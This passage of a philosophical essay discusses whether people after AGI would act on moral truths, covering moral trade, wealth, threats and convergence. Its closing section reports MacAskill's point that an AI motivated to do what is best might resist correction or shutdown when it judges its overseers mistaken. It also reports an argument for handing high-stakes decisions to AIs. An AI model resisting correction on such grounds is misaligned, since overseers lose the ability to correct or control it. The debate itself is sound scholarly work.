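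A realist could say that proper reflection might well approve of the gift, since many realists think we have special duties to the people we love. But the difficulty remains, because the buyer acts out of care for their partner, without waiting to find out whether the gift is justified.

The AI could try to explain its reasons, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought, with a much better mind, may not persuade you now. The comparison works best over short periods. Nobody could have persuaded the priest, but people who grew up with the internet could see the point without being better at reasoning. A view that sounds absurd at first could likewise become ordinary if the big decisions can wait for several generations, but it may not have time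 to if a few people make them soon after AGI.

Other people might want moral advice only within limits. They could ask an AI to reflect on ethics for them, provided it never questions their religion, their environmentalism or the priority of biological humans. Politicians similarly choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

AI companies will also affect how often people hear unwelcome advice. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that an AI which pushed a moral agenda would not be commercially viable, and that it would be a mistake for today's systems to announce that a particular moral theory is true. He would like them to help users reflect on their values, and thinks the market gives companies enough freedom to build them that way. But if customers prefer assistants that give them what they want, most people may never have to decide whether to act on an unwelcome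 moral conclusion.

### Does knowing what we ought to do settle what to do?

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a problem that would remain even if everyone were highly motivated. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five. Another property, which he calls ought-twin, is much like ought, except that we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide which of them to go by. It doesn't help to add that we ought to go by what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to go by what we ought-twin to do.

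Clarke-Doane distinguishes this from externalism. His question is about deliberation, and he thinks no further fact can settle it, only something like a commitment or an intention. An opponent might say that asking what we ought to do just *is* asking what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this claim is factual, it too has a twin, and if it expresses a commitment, his point stands.

This leaves open how often people would hesitate in practice. Someone who concludes that they ought to help a friend rarely wonders whether to be guided by what they ought to do or by some similar property. But the question is easier to take seriously if the moral truth is alien. A person who learned that the best future contained nothing recognisably human could accept this and still ask whether to pursue goodness or something similar that has a place for humans.

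Clarke-Doane also suggests that we may not need moral knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to save a drowning child, it is enough to know that the child will die without help and that we can help. Checking whether helping would also be good is, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". That seems right for the child, where the reasons are obvious. It is less convincing for a choice between two kinds of experience that nobody has ever had, where people may have no basis for choosing until they ask which is better.

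### Evidence from ethicists and students

In the interview, MacAskill gave vegetarianism and donating as examples of people accepting an argument and then doing nothing about it. There is some research on the first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed more than 500 American professors about their moral views and their conduct. Their results on eating mammals, such as cows and pigs, were:

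| Group | Rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad | Ate mammal meat at last evening meal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to think that regularly eating mammals is bad, but only 8 points less likely to report eating mammal meat at their last dinner. This looks like weak motivation, but the behaviour was self-reported, and one dinner is limited evidence of what someone eats regularly.

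The results of one experiment are somewhat more hopeful. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. They also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

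One reading and one discussion changed what some students bought as well as what they said. The researchers could not tell which part of the teaching was responsible. Students could also watch a video, so the teaching may have worked partly through disgust.

Both studies are weak evidence about people after AGI. The professors and students were choosing ordinary meals, often against habit, and many of them did not accept the moral argument. People after AGI might be far more certain of the moral truth and able to change their own desires. These changes could lead them to act on their moral beliefs, but they could also use the control over their desires to make sure their conduct never matches those beliefs.

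## Could weak or rare moral motivation be enough?

Even if the motivation reply is right, and most people who learn the moral truth care about it only a little or not at all, a realist can still hope that the future goes well. In a very rich world, people with only a slight wish to do good might still spend a lot of money on it. A few people who care a great deal might also get most of what they want by saving, persuading others or trading with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most promising of these routes and doubt that the others would be enough.

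### Would abundance make weak motives sufficient?

In "Convergence and Compromise", Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make society's decisions after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Selfish wants tend to run out, since a tenth house adds much less to your life than the first. The wish to do good runs out more slowly, because helping a thousand people is roughly ten times as good as helping a hundred. As people get richer, more of each extra dollar should therefore go to doing good.

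MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this with the utility function U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what you spend on yourself, y is what you spend on others, and f flattens out as x grows. For example, let f(x) be $10 million times the natural logarithm of x. Up to $10 million, another dollar spent on yourself adds more utility than a dollar given away, and after that it adds less. Someone with $5 million gives nothing, someone with $1 billion gives 99%, and someone with $1 trillion gives 99.999%. A weaker moral motive raises the wealth at which someone starts giving, but it hardly changes the share that a rich enough person gives.

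This argument works only if every selfish want has diminishing returns, and some may not. People might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have. Suppose the person in the example also collects galaxies, and each dollar spent on the collection adds 1.01 units of utility, however large the collection already is. They now give nothing at any level of wealth, because a dollar spent on the collection always adds 1% more utility than a dollar given away. So the moral motive can be weak in absolute terms, but it has to be stronger than every other motive without diminishing returns. An ideology could outweigh it as easily as a hobby could. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people will probably spend a larger share of resources altruistically as they get richer, but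 they don't expect altruistic spending to cover most resources or to favour the correct moral view.

"Convergence and Compromise" cites what very rich people do now as evidence. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The $50 billion is a rough estimate based on giving by people with over $30 million, which was about $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

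The 6% figure may make billionaires look less generous than they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving is perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their income. That would mean they spend $100–250 billion a year and reinvest the other $550–700 billion. The abundance argument is about what people do with money once they have enough for themselves, so the higher percentages are fairly encouraging for the realist. But nobody knows what the reinvested money is for. Its owners may plan to give it away later, or may just like owning more. Charitable giving also includes gifts to donors' old universities, which are not obviously attempts to do whatever is best.

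OscarD, commenting on the forum summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, suggested that people who are richer, happier and less damaged by childhood abuse may have more time and emotional capacity for ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but said that for the ultra-wealthy, thinking about ethics still competes with other leisure activities, and status still matters. He added that when helping others gets cheaper, it usually also gets cheaper for those others to help themselves, though animals are an exception.

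### Patient altruists

Most people would rather consume now than later, so anyone who invests instead will own a growing share of the world's wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that altruists are more likely to invest, because saving lets them help more people later, and that they might have more children for similar reasons. Altruists could then eventually control most resources without persuading or coercing anyone.

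This could take a long time. Suppose that altruists own 0.1% of all wealth and reinvest their whole 5% return, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3% a year. With these invented numbers, altruists would own 0.7% of all wealth after 100 years and 94% after 500. If people decide who owns the galaxies within a few decades of AGI, patient reinvestment will have made little difference. Growth may be much faster by then, but those decisions may also come sooner.

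Saving also enriches patient people of every kind, including those saving for their own million-year retirement and those with a misguided ideology. Billionaires already reinvest most of their income, and presumably few do it for the sake of distant generations. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it might be right to discount future value, in which case the most patient people would be making a moral mistake.

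### Persuading everyone else

OscarD suggested that a committed minority could win others over across many generations, which would also require little of the majority. He assumed that most people do only "the bare minimum of ethics required by polite society", and compared humanity's collective morality to an oil tanker, which a slow and steady tug can turn. The minority would raise that minimum, and everyone else would go along with it.

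This does sometimes happen. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under pressure from the US government, announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Few of them can have come to that view by asking what was best. But the example shows that people will also go along with whoever has the most power, which is why Moorhouse and MacAskill use it to explain away present-day moral agreement.

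OscarD replied to Moorhouse's worry about catchy false ideas by arguing that even if an idea's catchiness had nothing to do with its truth, people pursuing the truth would still push somewhat towards it. That seems right, but people in polite society mostly disapprove of conduct that they can see and care about. It is less clear that neighbours would ever disapprove of someone for using a distant galaxy badly.

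### Trading with everyone else

Moorhouse and MacAskill put most of their hope in partial AM-convergence, in which at least one person in a million, weighted by power, reaches the correct moral view and wants to spend most of their resources promoting the good. One in a million is about 8,000 people today. They could then engage in what the philosopher Toby Ord calls moral trade with others. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

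The same could happen with galaxies. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, and a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get almost everything it wants, even if the utilitarians started with very little. The two sides would probably trade claims to these resources before anyone left for space.

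Groups could also trade because some want things sooner, mind risk less, or care about particular kinds of star system. Superintelligent AI could help by finding deals and enforcing contracts. If it costs little to treat digital minds well, a minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do so.

Trade works well in the galaxy example because the majority doesn't much want distant galaxies. Trade is much harder between groups that value resources linearly, meaning that each group considers twice as many galaxies twice as good. Every galaxy one group gains is then a full loss to the other. The main exception is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good". For example, a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise might satisfy both people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom.

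Suppose people with the correct view start with 1% of all resources, and that a hybrid good would achieve 90% of the possible value on both sides' views. The best they could get from a trade that leaves the others no worse off is:

| What everyone else wants | Value achieved, on the correct view |
| --- | --- |
| A small region near home | Nearly 100% |
| As many galaxies as possible, with the hybrid good available | 9% |
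| As many galaxies as possible, with no hybrid good | 1% |

The middle figure is low because the others already have 99% and would accept the hybrid good in only a tenth of the galaxies. If the two sides had started with half each, both could have reached 90%.

Superficial similarity between views doesn't make compromise easier. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

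Much therefore depends on how many of the people with linear preferences hold the correct view. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a million is an altruist, altruists would make up only 1 in 100,000 of that group. If no hybrid goods are available and power is evenly spread, about one person in 20 would have to be an altruist for altruists to control half the resources in dispute, and they would all have to hold the correct view.

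Abundance makes this problem worse, because once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, their remaining wants are more likely to be linear. An early bargain might avoid this, since many people would still settle for modest goods. People who don't yet know what they will think after reflection might also agree to follow some widely endorsed process. But patient saving and slow persuasion both work only if the big decisions come late.

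### Threats and concentrated power

Threats could undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably wish Alice had never existed. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

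Carrying out threats could be worse still. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on making the worst things they can. If bads count as much as goods, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bads count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that law would easily solve this, because it is hard to define a harmful threat. For example, Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if this upsets her. They admit they have not looked into threats in depth.

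"Convergence and Compromise" argues that if nobody carries out threats, trade will probably lead to a mostly-great future unless the correct moral view is linear. If groups spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats, a mostly-great future looks likely only on a narrow set of views. On these views, value has an upper limit, bads don't count for much more than goods, and we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit.

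Trade also requires that people with good values have some power. Concentrating power is therefore worse for them than spreading it, even if the dictator is chosen at random and is as likely to have good values as anyone else. OscarD explained why, and MacAskill confirmed that this was the intended argument. If 1% of people have good values and trade works well, spreading power evenly gives them most of what they want, while a random dictator gives them a 1% chance of everything and a 99% chance of nothing. (People who seek power may also have worse values than average.) Majority rule has a different problem, because a majority could ban goods that only a minority values highly, as most rich countries do with MDMA and psychedelic drugs.

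One critic of the series objects that trade matters only if some but not all people reach the correct view and those people have significant power, a combination the critic considers very specific and perhaps unlikely. The first condition isn't very demanding, since it covers every case from almost nobody to almost everybody reaching the correct view. How demanding the second is depends on what everyone else wants. A tiny minority may be enough if the rest are easily satisfied, but if the rest have linear preferences, the critic is right that the minority would need a lot of power. These difficulties help explain why MacAskill puts the value of a surviving future at only 5–10% of the best feasible one, even though he thinks trade is the most likely way to get close to the best.

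### Why plan for convergence if it is unlikely?

In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary by MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username), the researcher Carl Shulman argued that worlds that converge on the best outcome should matter most to us. If the value of the future is the product of many factors, fixing one still leaves the rest wrong, and might only raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best outcome's to a billionth. But in a world that would otherwise converge, preventing one disaster, such as a permanent and capricious dictatorship, could secure the best outcome.

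MacAskill partly agreed. He said Shulman's point holds if there are 100 factors but may not if there are five, and that someone might be able to fix the last factor in a world that had got all the others right. People could also improve every factor together. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value of the future even if none of them improves on average. If all five factors in the toy model always took the same value, the average score would rise from about 3% to about 17%.

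MacAskill also separated two reasons why a good future might be easy to reach. He accepted Shulman's argument for the case where people converge on the best view and promote it, but rejected it for the case where the correct moral view is easy to satisfy. Reaching 100% on an undemanding view may matter less than reaching 100% on a demanding one, so we can't tell from the percentages alone which world has more at stake.

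"Convergence and Compromise" ends with a similar argument about three scenarios:

1. Almost no beings with different preferences converge.
2. Humans converge with each other, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with them.
3. A fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the humans-only scenario the least plausible, because whatever brought humans to one narrow target should work on other minds too.

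Seeking as much power as you can might add little value to the future, even if a lack of convergence seems to favor it. Suppose you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. (The second fraction is higher because you might influence a major decision or trade with others.) If you spend your life seeking power and end up with 100 times as much, the future achieves a millionth of that value instead, a gain of about one part in a million.

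Now suppose there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also gain one part in a million of the best future's value, and raising the value of the surviving future by one part in a million would gain 0.8 parts in a million. MacAskill thinks someone who devoted their life to either goal could do better than this.

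We can add probabilities to the comparison. Suppose you could raise the chance of survival by one in 10,000, which is worth ten parts in a million if there is broad convergence. Suppose also that the only alternative is no convergence, and that each strategy is useless in the other scenario. Then working on survival beats seeking power as long as broad convergence is more than about 9% likely. So you can prioritize survival because convergence might happen, even if you think it probably won't.

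The 10% in this example looks low for a world with broad convergence. If survival would instead lead to a future 90% as good as the best, each improvement in the chance of survival would be worth nine times as much. That would strengthen the case against seeking power and support the realist's view that survival is the larger problem.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, as MacAskill and Moorhouse concede, it doesn't apply to people who are already extremely powerful. Someone who could go from a thousandth of all power to a tenth would gain far more than one part in a million. Second, it compares a world without convergence, judged by your own values, with a world judged by the view that many different minds reached. MacAskill says he would care less about the world without convergence, because there he expects his considered preferences to be closer to common sense and less cosmic in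 scale. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxies with their own favourite experience, whatever anyone else thought, would not have this reason to care less about that world.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a philosopher named Rafael asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target they will probably miss instead of steadily improving society from where it is now. Moorhouse replied that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value. He said it would be a bad rule if following it meant centralising all power and hoping the ruler chose well. He added that the action with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hopes that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing concentrations of power. Rafael answered that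 the best nearby improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome overall.

### AIs that want to do what is best

If few humans want to promote the good *de dicto*, developers could try to build AIs that do. In *How to Make the Future Better*, the last main essay of the series, MacAskill says we might want AIs to be morally uncertain and to have this motive, because they would give people better moral advice and, if AIs ended up in control, would bring about a better future than AIs with other goals. He also thinks it is easier for developers to give an AI a good way of reasoning about ethics than a good set of values, because an AI that reasons slightly badly might correct itself, but one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them.

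He doubts that companies will build such AIs. Companies want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, and they probably haven't thought about the alternative. Such AIs would also conflict with a common safety goal, corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI that wants to do whatever is best has a reason to resist if it thinks those people are making a moral mistake, and the stranger the moral truth is, the more often that could happen. *Safe AI and moral AI* points out that an AI could follow the true principles of morality perfectly and still be unsafe for humans.

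A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* proposed pausing AI development now, partly to get companies to think about AIs with this motive and to find ways to make them safer. Another participant preferred to pause in about two years, when AI could help more with the research. The first commenter replied that AI may turn out to be unusually bad at philosophy, in which case waiting for its help would be a mistake.

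Bentham's Bulldog goes further in a guest post for Forethought, arguing that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. This would largely avoid the problem of human motivation, but only if humans agreed to hand over those decisions. People who would refuse an AI's moral advice about their own money seem unlikely to agree.
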